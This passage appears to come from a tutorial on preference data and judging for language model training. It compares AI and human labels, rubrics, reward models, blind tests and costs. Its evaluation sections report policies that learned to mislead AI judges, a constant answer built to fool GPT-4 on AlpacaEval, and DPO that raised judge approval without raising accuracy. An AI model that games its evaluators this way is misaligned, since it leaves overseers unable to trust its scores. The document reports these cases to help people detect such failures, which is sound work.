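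For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote four answers. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an openly licensed OpenAI model, which scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. Its instructions listed usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one, provided that the pair passed three tests:

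- The chosen answer scored above 6.
- The two scores differed by at least 2.
- The longer final answer had at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one.

Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 would therefore give a pair, if the lengths were close enough. Scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2 would not, because even the best answer is too weak to imitate. Scores of 8, 8, 7 and 7 would also fail, because a one-point difference could easily be noise. A separate prompt about safety used a scale from 1 to 5 and looser limits. Filtering left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger one.

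The length rule limits how much the judge's bias toward long answers can affect training but doesn't remove the effect. If the chosen answer were 40% longer in every pair, all the pairs would pass and the policy would still learn to write longer answers.

The same judge, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote most of the reasoning and answers for the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage. It then scored them on five qualities, and the developers kept only those with full marks on all five. The model therefore learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b, which later judged which of the model's answers were best. If the judge favours text that resembles its own, a tendency called self-preference, this arrangement reinforces it at each stage.

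The developers chose the judge partly for its licence, excluding Claude, Llama and OpenAI's proprietary models because their terms could restrict how others use the resulting models and data. Licensing is a sensible criterion for an open project, but it is unrelated to how well the judge represents Japanese readers.

On a Japanese translation of MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the larger model scored 7.82 out of 10, compared with 7.33 for the smaller OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI, judged the test. The published evaluation includes no human ratings and doesn't compare the models before and after DPO, so it is unknown how much the judge's preferences contributed.

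### Preference pairs without a verdict

Some methods create preference pairs without judging the answers. *Self-Steering Optimization* builds on an approach in which a developer prompts the policy once with a good principle and once with a bad one, then marks the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. This resembles Lambert's poems written with and without a constraint. But a bad principle can produce answers so strange that the policy would almost never write them otherwise, so it learns little from rejecting them.

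In *Self-Steering Optimization*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a copy of the policy to generate the pairs. When given a bad principle, the copy learned to prefer the policy's ordinary answer to its good one, which kept the rejected answers close to what the policy normally writes. This raised the length-adjusted win rate of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 35.0%, compared with 29.5% for the simpler method with good and bad principles and 22.0% for training on UltraFeedback.

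Xiang and colleagues present UltraFeedback as annotated data, but the annotator was GPT-4. Their result therefore compares two kinds of AI feedback, one of them based on other models' answers. A language model also judged the outcome. The paper claims to use no external models, but a much larger Qwen model wrote the principles in the main experiments. With an instruction-tuned Qwen2 model, the method lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 81.0% to 78.5%, a drop that checking the final answers could have caught.

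### Rubrics and checklists

LLM-jp-4's judge considered six qualities but returned a single number, so a developer can't tell whether an answer lost points for being wrong or for being dull. A rubric separates the criteria. For the goldfish poems, it might look like this:

| Criterion | Who checks it | "Gold turns slowly…" | "Goldfish go…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence starts with g | Program | 1 | 1 |
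| No sentence repeats another | Program | 1 | 0 |
| The poem is about a goldfish | AI judge | 1 | 1 |
| The poem contains an image | AI judge | 1 | 0 |

The first poem wins by 4 points to 2, so the pair can go into the training data. Fixed code checks half of the criteria, and the judge answers only narrow questions. The developer can also trace each mark to a criterion. For example, a judge that reads the third criterion literally might fail the first poem because it never names the fish, and the developer could then reword the criterion.

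According to Lambert, developers have more recently begun using rubrics as rewards, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers. The human judgement in a rubric is in the choice of criteria and weights. Two poems that meet every criterion tie, as they did under the letter-g check. If repetition matters three times as much to readers as imagery, a rubric that weights them equally will rank some pairs of poems wrongly.

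### A rubric against a reward model trained on people's choices

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two ways of applying human preferences. It looked at how computer-use agents (language models that operate a computer) should repair damage they have caused. For example, an agent that has posted a spreadsheet of employees' private data in a public chat channel could delete the message, check who still has access, tell the people affected, or do all three.

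To write the rubric, the researchers asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. Forty such responses yielded eight criteria, including speed, focus, likelihood of success, harmful side effects and respect for the user's choices. More than 200 other people then rated pairs of plans on these criteria and said which plan they preferred overall, giving 1,130 comparisons.

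The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote ten plans for each of 50 test situations. In one version, GPT-4.1 compared the plans using the rubric. In the other, a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 1,130 comparisons picked the plan it scored highest. The agent carried out the selected plan, and people compared the results with those of the same agent without plan selection.

People preferred the rubric version to the unaided agent 61% of the time and the reward-model version 67% of the time. On a scale like chess ratings, the gains were 75 and 120 points. The 45-point difference implies that people would prefer the reward model's choice to the rubric's about 56% of the time. This difference is less certain than the two gains because the reported significance tests compare each version with the unaided agent, not the two versions with each other.

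Li and colleagues think the reward model did better because it learned how the weight of each criterion changes with the situation. In their data, respect for the user's choices counted for more in mental health support scenarios, and speed in urban routing. The rubric given to GPT-4.1 listed both criteria but didn't specify how much each one mattered.

About a thousand human comparisons made a tiny model at least competitive with a far larger judge, which is encouraging for human data. But the rubric came from people's explanations, so the experiment compares two ways of using human input and doesn't test going without it. The two versions also used different models, and neither was used to train the agent. They only chose among ten existing plans, whereas a policy in training can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates.

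People also often disagreed about which plan was better. For the 130 pairs that two people rated, Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A single reward model can at best learn an average of their differing views.

### Ready-made reward models and the wrong kind of answers

Developers who download a reward model don't have to collect preference labels or train one themselves, and using it can improve a policy substantially. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, training with a ready-made reward model improved chat far more than training on mathematics did, but it made the policy worse at mathematics.

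A ready-made reward model reflects the judgements in its training data. One trained on LMArena votes reflects the preferences of the website's visitors. One trained on UltraFeedback reflects GPT-4's scores, so any human preferences in it come indirectly, through GPT-4.

Reward models also tend to be reliable only on answers like those they were trained on. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds trained on UltraFeedback, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On new pairs from the same dataset, the conventional Bradley–Terry model picked the preferred answer about 73–74% of the time. Without this training, the same Llama model did so 67.75% of the time when prompted to reason about the two answers. But on different kinds of data, language models trained to give their verdict in words beat the Bradley–Terry models by 10 to 45%.

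A change in the answers can mislead a reward model, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the better answer in each old comparison was also longer, and the difference in length l always equalled the difference in quality q. Scoring answers by q then fits the data perfectly, but so does scoring them by 0.5q + 0.5l, and collecting more comparisons of this kind can't show which formula is right.

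In a new policy's answers, length and quality are no longer linked. One answer is good and short (q = 2, l = 0), and another is poor and long (q = 0, l = 3). A reward model that learned the mixed formula scores them 1 and 1.5, so it predicts that 62% of people will prefer the poor answer. If people care only about quality, the true figure is 12%. Training against these scores then pushes the policy towards long, poor answers.

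When a team trains a reward model on its own policy's answers, those answers are at first similar to the ones the model scores, but the mismatch grows as the policy changes during training. With a ready-made reward model, the mismatch can exist from the start because the training answers came from another model, perhaps in another language or to other kinds of prompts. Developers can find the resulting scoring errors only by comparing the reward model's scores with another judgement of the new policy's answers.

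### Using people for some of the labels

Developers can use both human and AI labels. Bai and colleagues had people judge helpfulness and a model judge harmlessness. Mahan and colleagues instead used recorded preferences to train an AI judge. For each pair of responses, the judge wrote its reasoning and a verdict, and a program checked the verdict against the recorded preference. They then applied automatic preference optimisation to the judge, using DPO to favour reasoning that led to the right verdict. This raised its accuracy on UltraFeedback from 67.75% to 73.9%.

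Pooling human and AI labels may add little. Lee and colleagues found that it gave no improvement over human labels alone, although they thought other ways of combining the two might work.

Developers can instead use a few human labels to correct many AI ones. Liu and colleagues mention work from 2026 that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with limited human data, and proves that this can recover people's preferences under certain conditions. For example, suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. An AI judge picks the longer one in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On 400 other pairs, which people have also labelled, the judge picks it 10 percentage points more often than they do. Subtracting this bias from 60% gives an estimate that people prefer the longer answer 50% of the time.

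If the judge agrees with people on 78% of the shared pairs, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 455 human labels, so the 10,000 AI labels add the equivalent of only 55 human ones. If the judge agrees on 95% of the shared pairs and its bias is 3 points, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,700 human labels. More refined methods can get somewhat more out of a weak judge, but a large number of AI labels doesn't by itself make up for low agreement.

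A developer could also send only the doubtful pairs to people, such as those where the judge changes its choice when the answers swap places. If an AI label costs a tenth as much as a human one, having the judge label everything and people relabel a fifth of it costs 30% as much as having people label everything. However, this misses pairs where the judge is confident but wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers headings and bullet points will choose the answer that has them in either order. People therefore need to label a random sample of the confident cases too.

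### When are AI labels good enough?

The best evidence for AI labels is that people saw little difference between policies trained on them and policies trained on human labels, at least for summaries and helpful dialogue. Human labels are also a weaker standard than they may seem, because annotators often disagree and sometimes reward the wrong answer, as LMArena's voters did with harmful requests. A judge that applies written instructions consistently might do better, which could be why AI labels outperformed human ones on harmlessness in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

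AI judges have also become much more capable since 2023. In that experiment, larger judges agreed with people more often, so a current model would probably do better than PaLM 2. This somewhat weakens the objection that AI judges aren't capable enough.

Inherited bias is harder to dismiss. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that a judge can pass its biases on to the labels, and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them. If every stage of a project relies on similar models, the final scores may not reveal the bias. For LLM-jp-4, people would have to read a sample of the answers to find out whether Japanese users share gpt-oss-120b's preferences.

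Making a judge more capable also doesn't settle whose values it should apply. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and think a larger group of stakeholders should revise them. A better judge would follow the same principles more faithfully, including any that most people would reject. Lee and colleagues recommend treating labels from trained human experts who follow strict policies as the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

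## What does it take to add the missing parts, and what can be claimed without them?

A team that has only a programmatic evaluator can add human judgement without changing its training by asking people to compare the finished model's answers with the starting model's. This costs far less than collecting a preference dataset, and it shows whether people prefer the new answers, which the program can't measure.

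### A blind test of the finished model

For each prompt, both models write an answer. A person sees the two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. The prompts should resemble what users will ask, and none should come from the training data.

If a share p of n independent comparisons favours the new model, the 95% margin of error is approximately

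$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an even split, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 comparisons and 5 with 400. If people choose the new model in 224 of 400 comparisons (56%), the interval runs from 51% to 61%, so the preference is probably real. If they choose it in 212 (53%), the interval runs from 48% to 58%, which includes an even split.

Detecting a small improvement takes many human comparisons. If people prefer the new model 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of a result that excludes an even split. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the same chance takes about 780. The university textbook *Natural Language Processing* (Arabov, 2026) sets students a blind test with at least 200 judgements, a minimum that would usually detect a 60% preference but often miss a 55% one.

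The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Five people judging the same 80 pairs also produce 400 judgements, but if judgements of the same pair have a correlation of 0.3, these are equivalent to only 400/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 182, independent ones. The margin of error then grows from 5 points to 7. A new prompt therefore improves the estimate of a win rate more than another vote on an old one. The judgements should also come from many people, because 400 choices by one person mainly measure that person's taste.

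The team can also learn from pairs in which both answers pass the program's check. If readers keep rejecting repetitive goldfish poems, for example, the team may want to add a rule against repetition.

### Why the training score can't replace the test

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far a training score can diverge from accuracy. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy, measured by an answer matcher not used in training, stayed at about 20%.

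The judge's pass rate depends on three quantities:

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Here, a is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training raised f from 65% to 91% in the run Zhou examined most closely. The pass rate can't exceed accuracy by more than 1 − a, so the risk is greatest when the policy is usually wrong. Zhou created that situation deliberately by making the model answer without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, its accuracy was 76–88% and the pass rate exceeded it by only 9 to 13 points.

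Zhou's control experiment is encouraging for automatic preference optimisation. The same training raised accuracy by 3 points and left the gap almost unchanged when the labels came from an answer matcher instead of the judge.

If the matcher's check is sound, a rising pass rate on new problems is good evidence that a model solves more of them, but not that people find its explanations clearer, because the matcher does not check the explanations.

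### Check the AI judge as well

A team might use an AI judge for the final test to avoid paying people, but the judge can be badly wrong. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "model" that answered every request with the same irrelevant text, which they had designed to deceive the judge. It achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge. Constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time, so a developer might have dismissed the result as a problem only with deliberate cheating.

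Ordinary training can produce a similar failure. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, the model that judged LLM-jp-4's preference pairs, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train policies. When the judges gave a score immediately, the policies' training scores rose but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, which is the familiar pattern of overoptimisation.

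Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what the user asked. gpt-oss-120b also gave these policies high scores, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the answers. One of the policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, and ranked above much stronger models.

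A second judge is therefore not enough, even if it had no role in training. Zhou found that, after training, a panel of three judges from different model families still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

People need to label some of the same answers that the judge scores. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing financial language models, two AI judges, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, marked 3,000 answers and disagreed on 8.4%. One of the researchers labelled 252 disputed answers and 252 undisputed ones, using written rules and without seeing the judges' verdicts or which model had written each answer.

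The DeepSeek judge matched the human label on 91.4% of answers after the researchers weighted disputed and undisputed answers by how common they were. It matched about 60% of the labels on disputed answers and, by implication, about 94% on undisputed ones, so a plain average over the 504 answers would have given 77%.

Switching to the other judge raised the models' scores by 4 to 15 points but did not reverse any of the significant differences tested. So a judge can be reliable enough to compare models and still give misleading absolute scores.

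With human labels, a team can correct for a judge's errors by solving the formula above for accuracy:

$$a = \frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

If the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and it accepts 66% of a model's answers overall, the corrected share of good answers is 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction based on human-labelled examples, reported with a confidence interval.

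The correction can fail if the team measures the judge's error rates before training and applies them afterwards. Suppose training raises the share of bad answers that the judge accepts from 30% to 60%, without improving the model. The judge now accepts 78% of the model's answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 80% good answers, when the true figure is still 60%. The team needs fresh human labels on the trained model's answers.

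Agreement is usually lower when the labels record preferences. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 participants compared arguments on a single topic, and an AI judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. A person's agreement rate may be close to that. When the judge was compared with individual annotators, it matched the rest of the group at least as well as the annotator did in 84.1% of cases.

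Human labels can also mislead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people sometimes have no settled view and give an answer only because someone asked. A judge's agreement with such answers is weak evidence that the judge tracks real preferences. The paper recommends testing whether people's choices depend on how the question is framed. A simple way to do this is to show people some pairs twice, with the wording changed or the answers swapped.

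### What a full pipeline needs

Testing with people shows whether a model is better, but it doesn't train the model on their preferences. For that, a team needs the following, in this order:

1. Representative prompts. The team collects requests that match the intended use and sets some aside for testing.
2. Written instructions. They explain what annotators should value, how to weigh conflicting qualities and what to do in awkward cases.
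3. Suitable annotators. The team trains them, gives several people the same pairs and measures how often they agree.
4. Comparisons of the current model's answers. According to Lambert, answers from an earlier version or a close relative of the model can be recent enough.
5. A reward model, which the team checks on human choices that it didn't see in training.
6. Reinforcement learning against that reward model, with separate tests to detect overoptimisation.
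7. New comparisons of the trained policy's answers, followed by another round of training.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three steps in unusual detail. The dataset, from Nvidia, contains 40,476 pairs of answers covering general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. The prompts came from two collections of real conversations with chatbots. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged the answers. Those who judged science needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed software engineering experience.

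Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They explained their choice in a sentence or two. For code, they were asked to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. They could search the web but not use language models.

The reported agreement is very high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa (which penalises large differences more) of 0.890, but this was calculated after the data were filtered. For each pair, the researchers kept the three labels closest to each other and dropped the rest. They then removed pairs where even those three differed by more than 2 points.

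If five annotators give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the three closest labels are 1, 2 and 3. The pair stays in the dataset with an average of 2, which marks the second answer as better, even though two of the five annotators preferred the first. If the difference means the gap between the highest and lowest of the three labels, the last filter can never remove a pair with five valid labels, because at least three of the five must fall on the same side of zero, and labels on one side differ by at most 2.

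Filtering is a reasonable way to remove careless labels, but it also removes real differences of taste. A team that copies the method should report agreement before and after filtering.

HelpSteer3 can't supply the fourth step for a new model, because its answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024.

### Is the reward model good enough to train on?

The basic test of a reward model is how often it correctly predicts held-out human choices. All comparisons for one prompt should go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the model can score well by recognising the prompt.

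If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, as in InstructGPT's data, even a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single person's label at most about 84% of the time, so the target isn't 100%. If each person picks the majority's answer with probability q, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.73 when q is about 0.84.

Public benchmarks are useful for rejecting weak reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built one from 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three worse ones, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose.

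Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy with 17 of the reward models. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all led to similarly good policies, if they came from the same model family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Performance dropped sharply when either condition was not met, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. They therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one.

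The HelpSteer3 experiments show a similar mismatch. Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored 62.4 on Arena Hard before this training. The RM-Bench and JudgeBench benchmarks test whether a model can tell a better answer from a worse one.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the multilingual comparisons | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
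| Trained on the English comparisons | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Older Nvidia reward model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy, but each policy also trained on different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model. An AI judge scored Arena Hard, and the English reward model was more biased towards long answers, as many AI judges are.

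Most of RewardBench 2 tests whether an answer is correct, safe or on topic, not which of two good answers people prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 18,593 prompts that includes human preferences. It found that, among the best reward models at the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. None of these benchmarks contains the choices of a particular team's users, so the team still needs its own held-out comparisons.

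### What it costs

Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000. The supplier typically delivers the data in weekly batches over six weeks. The early batches help both sides settle the instructions, and the buyer often throws out much of that data. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

That schedule leaves little time to build the training code, the tests and a working version of the model, which must all be ready before the first batch arrives. Otherwise the annotators keep comparing answers from a model that the team no longer intends to use. A new customer may also have to wait for annotators, especially for mathematics and code, and the standard contract may prohibit publishing the data. Lambert expects even experienced teams to waste some of the money, and says many new projects avoid human data for these reasons.

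A blind test costs much less. If one comparison takes five minutes and annotators earn $30 an hour, each judgement costs $2.50. These figures are illustrative, and specialists would cost more.

| Purpose | Judgements | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot to find unclear instructions | 50 | $125 |
| Main test, with one comparison on each of 400 prompts | 400 | $1,000 |
| A second person's choice on 100 of those prompts | 100 | $250 |
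| Pairs shown again to the same person, with the answers swapped | 50 | $125 |
| Total | 600 | $1,500 |

This takes 50 hours of annotators' time. The team's own time for choosing prompts and writing instructions could easily cost more than the annotators' wages. If the team wants separate results for checkable and open-ended requests, it can use 200 prompts of each kind, which gives each result a margin of error of about 7 points.

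The team's next step depends on the result. If people dislike something that code can detect, such as answers in the wrong language, a new rule is probably the cheapest fix. If they object to tone or poor judgement, the team needs more comparisons. At the same rate, 3,000 comparisons would cost $7,500 per round. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reward models needed roughly 2,000 to do clearly better than chance, so 3,000 is not far above the minimum.

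Labelling a dataset on the scale of HelpSteer3, whose pairs have at least 121,000 labels after filtering, would cost about $300,000 in wages at the same rate. Five minutes per judgement is probably too low, because the annotators also had to read long conversations and explain their choices.

### Open datasets and rules fitted to human choices

A team can save most of this money by starting with published comparisons. The licences for HelpSteer3, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the volunteer-made Open Assistant dataset all allow commercial use. HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier Nvidia dataset, adds 9,125 pairs. Wang and colleagues consider HH-RLHF and Open Assistant lower in quality, partly because their answers came from weak early models.

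Some public preference datasets contain AI judgements instead of, or alongside, human ones. Nectar and UltraFeedback contain GPT-4's judgements, and Skywork-Preference mixes human and AI labels. OpenAI's terms may restrict some commercial uses of data that GPT-4 labelled.

One sensible plan is to train a reward model from the same model family as the policy on open human comparisons, and to spend the team's own budget on testing it. With 400 new comparisons of the policy's answers, the team can measure the reward model's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

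Another way to save money is to label extra pairs with simple rules. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) wrote rules for choosing the better answer, such as picking the longer one, the one with more numbers or the one with a more positive tone. They used a small labelled set to choose the rules and calibrate a statistical model that combined the rules' outputs. They then used this model to label many more pairs, and trained reward models on both kinds of label.

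The table shows how well the reward models predicted held-out choices, as an F1 score (precision and recall combined into one percentage). People labelled HH-RLHF and MT-Bench, and GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback.

| Dataset | Original labels | Without rule labels | Best result with rule labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | No gain |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.1 | No gain |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
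| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| MT-Bench | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored version | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback, rescored version | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 |

The rules helped most when few original labels were available, and adding too many rule labels often made the reward model worse. On HH-RLHF, increasing the human labels from 2,895 to 7,236 raised the score by 2.4 points, while adding the best set of rule labels raised it by 0.9 points.

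The rules agreed with human choices in HH-RLHF only 53% of the time. If a label agrees with the human choice with probability a and its errors are random, it carries roughly (2a − 1)² as much information as a human label. At 53%, one human label is worth about 280 rule labels, so 130,000 rule labels are worth fewer than 500 human ones. Their real value is probably lower, because the rules' errors aren't random.

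On MT-Bench, the combined rules agreed with 68% of the human choices they were fitted to. At that rate, about eight rule labels are worth one human label, which helps explain the larger gain. However, the test set had only 386 examples and the results fluctuated a lot. The gains in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from the best of many amounts of rule-labelled data, chosen using the same test set.

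Hauptvogel and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of these reward models. A policy would probably learn to exploit such rules, for example by writing longer answers. Rule labels therefore seem most useful as a temporary supplement for a team with about a thousand human comparisons. The team should drop them if they don't improve predictions of held-out human choices.

### What the evidence allows a team to claim

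A claim should be stated with the measurement that supports it. "Better aligned with human preferences" is too strong if the only evidence is that the model passes more automatic checks, even if it is true. The table lists claims that different kinds of evidence can support.

| Evidence | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| Higher pass rate on new prompts, using the training check | The model passes these checks more often on prompts like these |
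| Higher pass rate on a different, independently written check | The gain isn't limited to the check used in training |
| Higher score from an AI judge that nobody has validated | This judge gives the model's answers higher scores |
| AI judge's score, corrected with human labels on the same models' answers | People would probably prefer the model at about this rate, within a stated margin |
| Blind human comparisons | These people preferred the model's answers on these prompts |
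| The same result with other annotators and other kinds of prompt | The preference extends to those groups and uses |

A team that trains on human comparisons and completes the full pipeline can say that it used RLHF, but it still needs a human test before it can say that people prefer the result. A model trained only on a program's labels can also win such a test, in which case the team can report the preference but shouldn't describe the training as RLHF.

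The source of the labels should be stated just as plainly. According to Arabov's textbook, automatic or model-generated preferences "must not be described as verified human judgements". This mistake is easy to make because a file of chosen and rejected answers is called "preference" data and looks the same whether a person, GPT-4 or a few lines of code chose between them.

To keep the sources apart, the team can record for each pair which models wrote the answers, who or what compared them, which version of the instructions or code applied, and whether anyone later changed the label. The published description should give the number of pairs from each source, how many the team removed, and why.

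Many teams start with an instruction-tuned model that its developer has already trained on human comparisons. These teams can claim that their own training stage used no human preference data, but not that the finished model was trained without any.

For an invented model, the description might read:

> An answer matcher and a set of unit tests labelled all 60,000 preference pairs in this training stage. No person compared these answers. The starting model's developer had trained it on human preferences. In a separate blind test, 40 paid English-speaking adults compared the new model with the starting model on 400 everyday requests, one comparison per request. They preferred the new model in 224 cases (56%, 95% interval 51% to 61%).
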